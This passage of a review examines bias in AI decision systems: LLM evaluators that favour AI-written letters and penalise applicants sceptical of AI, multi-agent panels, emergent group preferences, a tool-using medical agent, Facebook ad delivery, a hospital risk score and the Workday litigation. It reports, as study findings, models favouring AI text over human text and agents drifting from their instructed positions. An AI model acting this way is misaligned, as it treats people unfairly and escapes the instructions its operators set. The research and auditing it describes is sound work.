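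Even small differences can change a shortlist. In the worst case, the 25 strongest candidates for a job all used Llama 3.1 8B to write their letters, and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. The choice of model then pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Random variation in the letters and scores pushed out about two even when everybody used the same model. Strong and weak applicants in a real pool would use a mixture of tools, so the effect would normally be smaller.

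The evaluators seem to have reacted to style and content, and showed little sign of recognising particular authors. They rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement and were easy to read. Once Pagan and colleagues accounted for such features, which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more about the evaluators' judgements.

### Better writing and better applicants

Evaluators that reward readable letters that fit the job may prefer AI-written text because it is better. Yu and colleagues raised this objection to Laurito's study, suggesting that the models might communicate more effectively. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that they had asked people to choose as well for this reason. The human texts weren't easy to beat either, since sellers often hire professionals to describe products and scientists work hard on their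 abstracts. Kulveit and colleagues also argued that effectiveness depends on the audience, and that if AI text is more effective only at persuading other AIs, that is the problem they set out to study.

Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where human raters judged the original better. However, only three people rated each comparison, and Pagan and colleagues used no human raters. The studies make it plausible that models overvalue AI text, but they don't establish by how much.

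The objection also overlooks that, in hiring, both texts in each pair describe a candidate with the same experience and skills, even if the AI version is better written. Good writing can be evidence of ability when applicants do it themselves, but it is much weaker evidence when a model writes for them.

People who write their own applications or use a weaker model lose out. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of keeping up a "gate tax", and people without money or technical confidence may be unable to keep up. Pagan and colleagues make a similar point about applicants who rely on free models running on their own computers, though many of the stronger chatbots also have free versions. The law doesn't protect people on the basis of their writing tools, but if access to good tools varies with age, disability or race, the choice of tool becomes a proxy for those characteristics, and a preference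 for AI text could amount to indirect discrimination.

Applicants who avoid AI on principle may also hurt their chances by saying so. In an experiment in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models compared résumés that differed only in the candidate's stated attitude to AI. The models penalised sceptics, even though the sceptical version was constructive and stressed checking and accountability. An employer might want those qualities in someone who will supervise its agents.

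## Tests of whole systems against their parts

Matched tests usually examine one decision by one model. A company may instead have several agents discuss each application, or give one agent a set of specialised tools. Testing each part separately would take less work than testing every combination, but it is only useful if the results predict how the whole system treats people. The studies that measured both the parts and the whole system suggest that a part's own bias score predicts the system's bias poorly, and that the way the part reacts to other agents predicts it much better.

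### How a vote can widen a gap

A system can be more biased than any of its members even if they never communicate. Suppose three agents each assess 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, and the majority decides. Each agent wrongly rejects 10 men and 20 women, a gap of 10 percentage points.

If all three reject the same 20 women but each rejects a different 10 men, the vote rejects 20 women and no men, and the gap doubles to 20 points. If all three reject the same 10 men but each rejects a different 20 women, the vote rejects 10 men and no women, so the men are now at a disadvantage.

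The three gaps are identical in both cases, so knowing them isn't enough to predict the result. Someone who knew which applicants each agent rejected could calculate it exactly. The result is harder to predict when the agents confer, because they may change one another's minds.

### Panels that debate income and credit

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 panels of language models with their individual members. Most panels had three members, though a few had four or five. Twelve panels predicted whether 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as education and occupation. The other eight predicted whether 763 customers of a German bank were a high credit risk.

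The panels used two discussion formats. In "Memory", each agent read the discussion so far before answering. In "Collective Refinement", the agents first answered independently and then revised their answers after reading the others' drafts. A discussion ended when everyone agreed. If the agents still disagreed after five rounds, the last agent's answer counted.

The researchers mainly illustrate their results with the accuracy gap, the difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women. The table shows this gap for two income panels, along with the gaps in true positive rate and precision, all in percentage points. Precision here is the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000 who did.

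| | Accuracy gap | True positive rate gap | Precision gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First panel** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 10.8 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Mistral Nemo alone | 11.5 | 15.1 | 21.1 |
| Memory | 13.3 | 0.3 | 10.8 |
| Collective Refinement | 13.6 | 14.7 | 11.7 |
| **Second panel** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 9.5 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 10.8 | 2.3 | 19.5 |
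| GPT-4.1 alone | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| Memory | 9.2 | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| Collective Refinement | 7.7 | 0.3 | 25.3 |

When bias was measured by accuracy, the first panel was more biased than any of its three members in both formats, and the second was less biased than any of its members. Madigan and colleagues conclude that one can't predict a panel's behaviour from its members.

Whether discussion made a panel more biased depends on the measure. In the other columns, the first panel had smaller gaps in true positive rate and precision with Memory than any of its members. With Collective Refinement, the second panel had a larger precision gap than any of its members.

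An accuracy gap is also weak evidence of discrimination in this dataset. In the full data, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000. An agent that answered "no" for everyone would treat men and women identically, yet it would be correct for about 70% of the men and 89% of the women, a gap of 19 points.

The differences also rest on few people. About a third of the people in the full data are women, so a sample of 488 should include about 160 women, about 18 of them high earners. The first panel's Memory result is 1.8 points above its most biased member, or about three women's cases. One high-earning woman changes the women's true positive rate by more than five points, so even the difference between 0.3 and 14.7 could be due to two or three women. The study gives no error bars or other estimate of chance variation, so it is hard to tell which of these differences are real.

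The prompts also differed. Models answering alone only had to give an answer, while panel members also had to give a reason. Karvonen and Marks found that asking for reasons can change a model's bias, so some of the difference between panels and models answering alone may come from the prompts rather than from discussion.

### Long tails and small baselines

Panels were rarely more biased than all of their members. Across both datasets, the study reports 37 accuracy gaps for panels. Three were larger than every member's gap, 11 were smaller than every member's, and 23 fell within the members' range or tied with one end of it. If a three-member panel's gap were another draw from the same distribution as its members' gaps, it would be the largest of the four about a quarter of the time.

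Madigan and colleagues summarise all their results with the proportional change

(panel's gap − member's gap) / member's gap.

They calculated this for each member of each panel. For the income panels, the median change was a reduction on five of the six measures, including 3% for the accuracy gap, 12% for the gap in false positive rates and 80% for the gap in true positive rates. On the sixth measure, the precision gap, the median change was a 6% increase.

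The distributions also had long tails. At the 99th percentile, the panel's accuracy gap was more than twice the member's, and its precision gap was about ten times the member's. The warning that panels can amplify bias tenfold is based on these results.

The largest ratios are due in large part to small denominators. One panel consisted of GPT-4.1, with a precision gap of 15.3 points, Grok 4 (2.3) and Claude Sonnet 4 (27.7). With Memory, the panel's gap was 25.6 points, which is 8% smaller than Claude's but more than 1,000% larger than Grok's, or (25.6 − 2.3)/2.3. A company that replaced Grok with this panel would have good reason to worry about the increase, but the difference in percentage points is a better measure of the harm than the ratio.

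### Whether biases add up

Researchers can study how bias spreads in a more controlled way by planting it. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict whether students would fail a course, and secretly told some of the agents to favour one sex in borderline cases. The experiment shows what happens to a known bias as it passes through a system, but it can't show how discrimination arises by itself, because the bias was instructed.

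Their measure is the shift in predicted failure rates towards the favoured group:

shift = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂).

Here b is a group's predicted failure rate without the planted instruction, and r is the group's rate with the instruction. Group 1 is the favoured group. If the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate from 30% to 15% and raises men's from 30% to 35%, the shift is 0.20.

In the largest system, one agent summarised patterns in the data and a second made predictions. A conventional statistical model made its own predictions, and a third agent, the judge, decided the cases on which the two disagreed. The researchers planted a bias towards women in each agent separately and then in all three at once. The results for mathematics students were:

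| Model | Sum of the three separate shifts | Shift with all three biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

A plausible explanation for Gemini's result is that the judge saw only the disputed cases. Biasing the judge alone therefore had almost no effect, with a shift of 0.008. A biased predictor creates more disputes, but an unbiased judge can resolve them fairly. When both are biased, the predictor sends more cases to a judge that shares its bias.

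Wu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that systems can amplify bias beyond the sum of their agents' biases, and report similar patterns across models. Their figures clearly show this amplification only for Gemini. GPT-5.4's excess is within the margins of error, and the other three models fell short of the sum. In a smaller Gemini system without the statistical model or the judge, the joint shift was 0.497, less than the 0.704 sum of the separate shifts. Adding up the agents' biases can therefore overestimate or underestimate the system's bias, depending on which agent decides which cases.

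### A preference that appears only in a group

The studies so far started with agents that were already biased. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) found that a population can develop a preference even when its members seem to have none.

In one experiment, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. All 24 came to use the same letter, even though nothing rewarded agreement across the population and the agents weren't told they were part of one.

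When the choice was between Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 with an empty memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. It picked M 48.7% of the time in its second meeting and 56.3% in its third. After that, agents met others who already favoured M, so choosing M succeeded more often, and the preference grew.

The preference came from how the agents reacted to failure. Consider an agent that has failed twice, once with each letter:

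- If it played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, it picked M next 84.8% of the time.
- If it played Q and met M, then played M and met Q, it picked Q next only 45.1% of the time.

These histories are mirror images, so an agent that treated the letters alike would give the same figure for both. The agents were neutral before their first meeting but didn't react neutrally to experience. Testing a single agent with an empty memory wouldn't detect this.

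Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested those reactions directly. They measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five meetings. They used these probabilities to simulate whole populations, and the simulations closely matched populations in which the models themselves played. Testing a single model could therefore predict the group's preference, but it took 1,365 questions instead of one.

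### More agents, less luck

Flint and colleagues used this method to compare populations of different sizes across four models and 11 pairs of words. Interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create a preference where there was none. For example, a single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger populations were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of populations that settled on "African" rose with their size:

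| Number of agents | Share settling on "African" |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

One or two lucky matches can decide the outcome in a group of three, but in a group of 1,000 the luck averages out, and a slight bias in how agents react to their memories almost always decides it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A trial with a few agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a system with hundreds will behave.

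Both studies tested arbitrary conventions, and neither measured how agents treat people. Some of the words name social groups, but the agents used them only as signals to match, so no one was hired or rejected as a result of a population settling on "African". Flint and colleagues describe the bias as "internal to the coordination process". Ashery and colleagues leave norms about gender and race to future work. It is an open question whether agents would develop a shared preference for hiring one group in the same way.

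### Predicting a debate from its members

The experiments in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) are closer to decisions about people. Some groups of agents had to assign tasks, such as coordinating security and arranging food, to Jane or John. After choosing independently, each agent saw the others' choices and could change its own.

Okawa describes such debates with an equation from the physics of magnets, similar in spirit to the order parameters that Caticha and colleagues used. Let m be the share of agents choosing one option minus the share choosing the other. In simplified form, its average value in the next round is

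m′ = tanh(km + b).

The function tanh keeps m between −1 and 1. The number b is the agents' own bias, and k is their tendency to conform, relative to the randomness of their answers. Suppose b is 0.1 and the group starts evenly split. If k is 2, the share choosing the favoured option rises to 55%, 65%, 80%, 93% and 97% over five rounds. If k is 0.5, the share also reaches 55% in the first round but levels off at 60%. In a large group, the threshold is k = 1, above which even a tiny bias can grow into near-consensus.

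Okawa's experiments followed the same pattern, although the change is more gradual in small groups. Groups of agents quickly reached a biased consensus when the models' temperature was low. Raising the temperature, or letting each agent see fewer of the others, weakened that consensus. Some models had little gender bias of their own but conformed a good deal, so testing one agent alone would understate how biased a group of them could become.

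Okawa also tested whether one can predict a mixed group's behavior from its members. The equation's numbers for GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek, taken from groups of three identical agents, closely predicted what happened when the three models debated together. The mixed groups reached a weaker consensus, with m between −0.5 and 0.2, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups.

Madigan and colleagues compared each panel's bias with the bias of its members alone, whereas Okawa also measured how strongly each model followed others, so their results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Okawa's task was also simpler, since agents chose between two options and saw only one another's choices. It is unclear whether the equation would work as well when agents can read and respond to arguments.

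### Opinions that drift in conversation

A longer conversation can change what agents support even when they all start out agreeing. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) told pairs of agents to hold the same strong view on a political topic and had them exchange 20 messages. They tested nine models on eight topics, including immigration and racial attitudes, with 50 conversations for each combination the models would take part in. The agents often changed sides, mostly from conservative to liberal positions. Questionnaires given to single models did not detect this tendency.

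Since the partner had started with the same view, its opening arguments can't explain the change. But the set-up may have exaggerated the change. Another model classified the opinion in each message, and the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions to match. The classifier was good but not perfect, so one mistake could have put a different opinion in an agent's instructions. The study also measured political opinions, not decisions about people. It is relevant to discrimination because it suggests that an agent may not keep to the position its instructions gave it. A company that relies on a fairness instruction should therefore check that the instruction still works late in a conversation.

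### Inside an agent that uses tools

A single agent can also have parts that treat groups differently. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) studied a medical agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. A language model runs the agent, choosing among tools for tasks such as classifying the image, outlining structures in it and writing a report, then combines their results into an answer. The researchers tried five language models in this role, on 2,500 questions from one set of cases and 2,000 from another. They compared men with women and patients under 60 with older ones.

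The overall differences in accuracy were mostly small. With Qwen3-VL, the agent answered 67% of questions in the first set correctly, and its accuracy differed by 2.1 points between the age groups. If half the questions concerned each group, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.5 points on average. The same comparison had the largest gap in equalized odds, at 20.8 points (confidence interval 8.9 to 33.7). Equalized odds is harder to interpret here than in hiring, because no answer option is inherently favourable to the patient.

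Xu, Jin and Li then looked for differences at three stages.

**Which tools the agent used.** When the agent used the tool that outlines structures, the accuracy gap between groups reached 50 points. In the first set of questions, there was almost no gap when it used the classifier. In the second set, the gaps were largest when it used the tool that displays images, so a tool that causes no trouble with one group of patients may not be safe with another.

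To compare how the agent moved between tools, they calculated how often each tool followed each other tool for each group, then subtracted one group's figures from the other's. If the agent went from the classifier to the report writer for 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the difference would be 10 percentage points. In the second set, the agent more often returned to the classifier after displaying the image when the patient was male. A different route isn't necessarily worse, since patients may need different checks, but it can reveal unequal treatment that doesn't show in the final answers.

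To assess how the agent reasoned from the results, the researchers had another model score the quality of its final responses. They also counted mentions of age or sex and cautious words such as "possibly". In the first set, Qwen3-VL used on average 5.3 more cautious words per response for one sex than for the other. The confidence interval ran from almost zero to 14.4, which suggests that a few very long responses may account for much of the difference.

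These three results show where to look for a problem, but they don't divide the overall gap into three causes, because they are on different scales and don't add up to it. Even the 50-point gap doesn't prove that the outlining tool is biased. The agent may have used it on only a few cases, or on harder cases in one group than in the other. Running the same cases again with the tool switched off would show whether the gap disappears.

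## Field studies and legal cases on deployed systems

Outsiders can rarely switch off part of a system that a company uses on patients or applicants, so they have to study its results, or sue the company and ask for its records.

Two of the best-explained cases, both published in 2019, involve older algorithms rather than agents: the software that decides who sees an ad on Facebook, and a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. In both, researchers worked out how an ordinary goal led to unequal treatment.

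### Why a neutral job ad reached fewer women

Facebook sells advertising space by auction. Whenever it can show somebody an ad, its software adjusts the advertisers' bids for how likely that person is to respond to each ad, compares them, and shows the winning ad. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see their ads, and the auction determines which of those people see them.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019, *Algorithmic Bias?*) ran an ad in 191 countries for careers in science and technology, and addressed it to both men and women. About 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so the gap didn't arise because the software had learned that women were uninterested. Differences between countries in women's education and employment didn't explain the gap either.

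The career ad reached fewer women because other advertisers pay more to reach them, especially younger women. An advertiser that bids the same for everybody therefore loses more of the auctions for women. Suppose it bids 1 cent per view, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 cents for a man and from 0 to 2.4 cents for a woman. It then wins 50% of the auctions for men and about 42% of those for women. If there are as many auctions for women as for men, 20% more men than women see the ad.

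A company that raises its bid for women to sell them shampoo therefore keeps some of them from seeing the career ad, without knowing that the ad exists. The disparity comes from competition between bidders, so an auditor who examined only the career ad and its settings would find nothing wrong.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, found a second mechanism, the software's own predictions about who would find an ad relevant. They bought Facebook ads for different jobs and targeted them all at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi companies were 75% Black. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences in which a viewer's region indicated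 race.

To test whether users caused the skew themselves by clicking on some ads and ignoring others, the researchers ran ads with images so nearly transparent that software could read them but people couldn't see them. Ads with invisible images of stereotypically male subjects still went to more men, so Facebook's software was predicting relevance from the image. Ads with larger budgets also reached a higher share of women, as one would expect if women cost more to reach.

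A lumber ad might reach mostly men because more men have experience in forestry. To control for such differences in qualifications, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) paired ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. Domino's drivers, for example, were mostly men, while Instacart had many more women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's ad than for the Instacart ad. The study found no such difference on LinkedIn, so a platform can apparently deliver job ads without this skew.

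### Attempts to correct ad delivery

In 2019, Facebook settled with American civil rights groups and stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by sex or age. The change removed one way for advertisers to discriminate deliberately, but it didn't address the two mechanisms above, which work even when an advertiser targets everybody. It also made one possible remedy harder, since advertisers could no longer run a separate campaign for women and bid more in it.

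In a later settlement, reached with the US Department of Justice in 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. It would build a system that compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who were eligible to see it, and adjusts later bids to make the two groups more similar. By the end of 2023, among ads with enough views to measure, the difference between the groups had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of ads by sex and for 81% by estimated race.

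Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real ads in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The system reduced the differences between groups, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers added that the settlement counts views instead of people, so Meta could satisfy it by showing an ad to fewer members of the favoured group. They designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost.

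European equality bodies have since examined Facebook's job ads. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports on a decision of 18 February 2025 by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. The Institute found that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute accepted tests by the campaign group Global Witness as enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. The presumption matters because it leaves the company, which can see inside the algorithm, to rebut the charge.

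France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to NDTV, it called the system indirect discrimination based on sex and gave Meta three months to report what it had done in response. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. Both are official findings of discrimination, but neither forces Meta to change anything, because the French body made recommendations and the Dutch Institute's decisions aren't binding.

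### Medical need measured in dollars

In the hospital case, the disparity came from the goal the software was given. American health systems run programmes that give the sickest patients extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their care. Many chose patients using commercial software that predicted each patient's costs for the following year. Costly patients tend to be ill, and health systems have good cost records, so cost seemed a reasonable stand-in for medical need.

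Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, checked an algorithm against the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large hospital. The algorithm didn't use race. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for a care programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so by this count Black patients had to be about 26% sicker to qualify.

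Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score because the health system spent less on them. They cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance from a clinic and distrust of doctors can lead people to get less care than they need, and doctors may also treat Black patients differently. Suppose the score is based on a patient's cost, which is their level of illness multiplied by the amount the system spends per unit of illness. If the system spends a fifth less per unit on one group, its members need to be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as ill to get the same score.

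The researchers could find this bias only because they had a separate measure of health. Comparing predicted with actual costs would not have revealed it, since the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers estimated that without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, up from 17.7%.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than if they had been as healthy as white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They didn't have to adjust anyone's score by race. They measured the reduction in stored records, though, not by following who later received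 care.

A hiring agent can have the same problem if its employer defines a successful hire as someone who stays for two years. If women leave sooner because the company handles parental leave badly, the agent will learn to rate women as worse hires. More data or a better model would only help it predict more accurately who stays, which is the wrong measure of a good hire.

### The allegations against Workday

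The researchers in these studies could examine the records or buy the ads. Job applicants usually can't do either, and several have sued instead. The most prominent case is against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes Mobley's allegations. Mobley had allegedly applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. One job required the same qualifications as the contract work Mobley was already doing for the company that was hiring. Mobley applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

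Mobley's résumé listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. The court accepted that software could plausibly infer both race and age from this. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, language models favoured candidates who mentioned Morehouse, so one can't tell from the proxy alone whether a system will favour or disfavour a group.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday's software learned what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing workforces, and so may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said its tools consider only qualifications and "are not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Even if this is true, the tools could still discriminate, as the hospital algorithm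 did without using race.

In one allegation of emergent discrimination, the plaintiffs claim that a tool called Workday Assessment Connector can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday said at a hearing that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

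The other tools in the case are simpler. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them, and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants who might suit a new job. As described, these are scoring and search tools rather than agents, since they don't interview anybody or carry out a whole recruitment on their own.

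### How much a hundred rejections can prove

A plaintiff can bring a disparate impact claim without proving that anyone intended to discriminate or gave an instruction to do so. In his case against Workday, Mobley has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a protected group to fare significantly worse.

In 2024, Mobley only had to show that his claims against Workday were plausible. The court likened his more than 100 rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants who shared his characteristics. It also relied on the timing of the rejections and on the allegations that Workday's training data were biased.

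Comparing Mobley's applications to those of a hundred different people makes his statistical evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred people who shared his race, age or disability would have different résumés, but Mobley's applications also shared any weaknesses unrelated to a protected attribute.

The rejections are still unusual. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer and the results were independent, fewer than 1 in 2,000 people would be rejected 100 times in a row. But chances vary widely between people and jobs. Someone with a 2% chance per application would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections. And among millions of applicants, those with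 the worst results are the most likely to sue.

So the rejections are a reason to investigate, which is roughly how the court treated them. Proving discrimination would require comparing many applicants with similar qualifications, some in the protected group and some outside it.

### What the court has decided

Workday argued that the employment laws didn't apply to it because it was only a software vendor. The laws cover employers and their agents, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court ruled that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have handed it part of their traditional role, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40 would not be liable, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision.

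At the hearing, the court asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer wouldn't know, so it couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor were exempt too, nobody would be liable. But the court dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because Mobley's argument that Workday knew about its tools' effects didn't show that it intended them.

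In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to join individually. The standard of proof at this stage was low, and the ruling's only direct effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the suit. More than 15,000 people have joined. The table below separates the two sides' positions from what the court had decided by late November 2026.

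| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | Court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Yes | No | Plausible, not decided |
| Did Workday intend this? | Yes | No | Claim dismissed in 2024, for lack of supporting facts |
| Can the vendor be liable? | Yes | No, its customers decide | Yes, if employers delegated hiring functions to it |
| Can applicants bring disparate impact claims under the age law? | Yes | No | Yes |
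| Did the tools score the people who joined? | Yes | No evidence for most of them | Not decided |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Yes | No | Provisionally, on age only |

An amended complaint against Workday alleged that its tools used employment gaps and medical leave, which could stand in for disability (HR Dive, 2026). In 2026, the court let these proxy allegations support an existing disability claim but struck out a new theory about race because it had not given permission to add one, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. That ruling was procedural and is separate from the race claim the court allowed in 2024. In July, the court also refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether the age discrimination law covers applicants' disparate impact claims, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes.

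In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes defined by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Workday argued that no single practice affected everybody, because the tools came from two different companies, had learned from different data and worked differently for each customer. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

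### Records the plaintiffs can't get

The plaintiffs suing Workday need to compare outcomes between groups, and their case shows how hard it is for outsiders to get the data. In 2025, they asked for records showing which groups people belonged to in the data Workday had used to test its models for bias. Workday said no such records existed, and the court accepted this in its discovery order (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025).

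The plaintiffs suing Workday also asked for the results of the company's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* why the court refused in May 2026. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so the results were confidential. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but the court held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit didn't oblige the company to reveal them. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results confidential.

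The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts, that data belongs to the employers, yet some employers told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that this part of the ruling depended almost entirely on the wording of the contracts. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. These reports could show whether the company knew of possible disparities, but they cover only one of the more than 11,500 organisations that use the software.

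Workday now argues in its defence that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Both points may be correct, and they weaken the case. But they are evidence only that nobody has measured the effect on older applicants, so there may still be one.

The plaintiffs applied to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday also argues that they reported the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or silence. This comparison would be useful if it covered everyone who applied. Most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so similar results for a few unsuccessful people are little evidence of whether older applicants had a lower chance of success.

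An expert who had applicants' ages could do much better. Suppose employers with the feature on interviewed 10% of applicants under 40 and 6% of older ones, while employers with it off interviewed 10% and 8%. The age gap would be four percentage points with the feature on and two with it off. The feature would be the likely cause of the difference if the two sets of employers and their applicants were otherwise alike, but it might not be if employers that already preferred younger staff were more likely to switch it on.

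### Other hiring and lending cases

A case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup was much easier to explain because it involved an explicit rule. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 without admitting wrongdoing. One applicant had discovered the rule by applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only as the younger person. This was in effect a matched test with one pair of applications. With a language model, a difference within a single pair would be hard to tell from noise.

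Applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in California in January 2026. It is often mentioned alongside the Workday case but makes a different complaint. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's hiring software profiled and scored applicants without enough disclosure, which they say raises questions under consumer-reporting law. They could win without showing that the scores were biased. But a right to see their scores would give applicants some of the evidence that Mobley lacks.

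The Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company failed to test its models for such effects. The default rate is a simple example of a proxy. It may help predict repayment, but using it means judging applicants partly by what earlier students at their college did. The case involved an underwriting model rather than an AI agent, and because it ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

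### An AI interviewer at work

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a full agent, a voice system that interviewed job applicants by asking questions and responding to their answers. Working with a recruitment company, they randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to be interviewed by the agent, to be interviewed by a human recruiter, or to choose between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made all the hiring decisions.

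Applicants whom the agent interviewed received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by a human, and more of them were still in the job after a month. They reported gender discrimination about half as often. Because applicants were randomly assigned to the agent or a human, differences between the applicants can't explain these results. The Workday case lacks this advantage because employers chose whether to use the features.

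It is encouraging evidence about interviewing, but weaker evidence about discrimination. Applicants can report only what they notice, and they may not notice if an interviewer treats them politely and marks them down afterwards. The agent also had little opportunity to discriminate, since it didn't choose whom to interview or hire. An agent that made these choices and learned from the results could still develop the habits that Wu and colleagues found in their hiring game.

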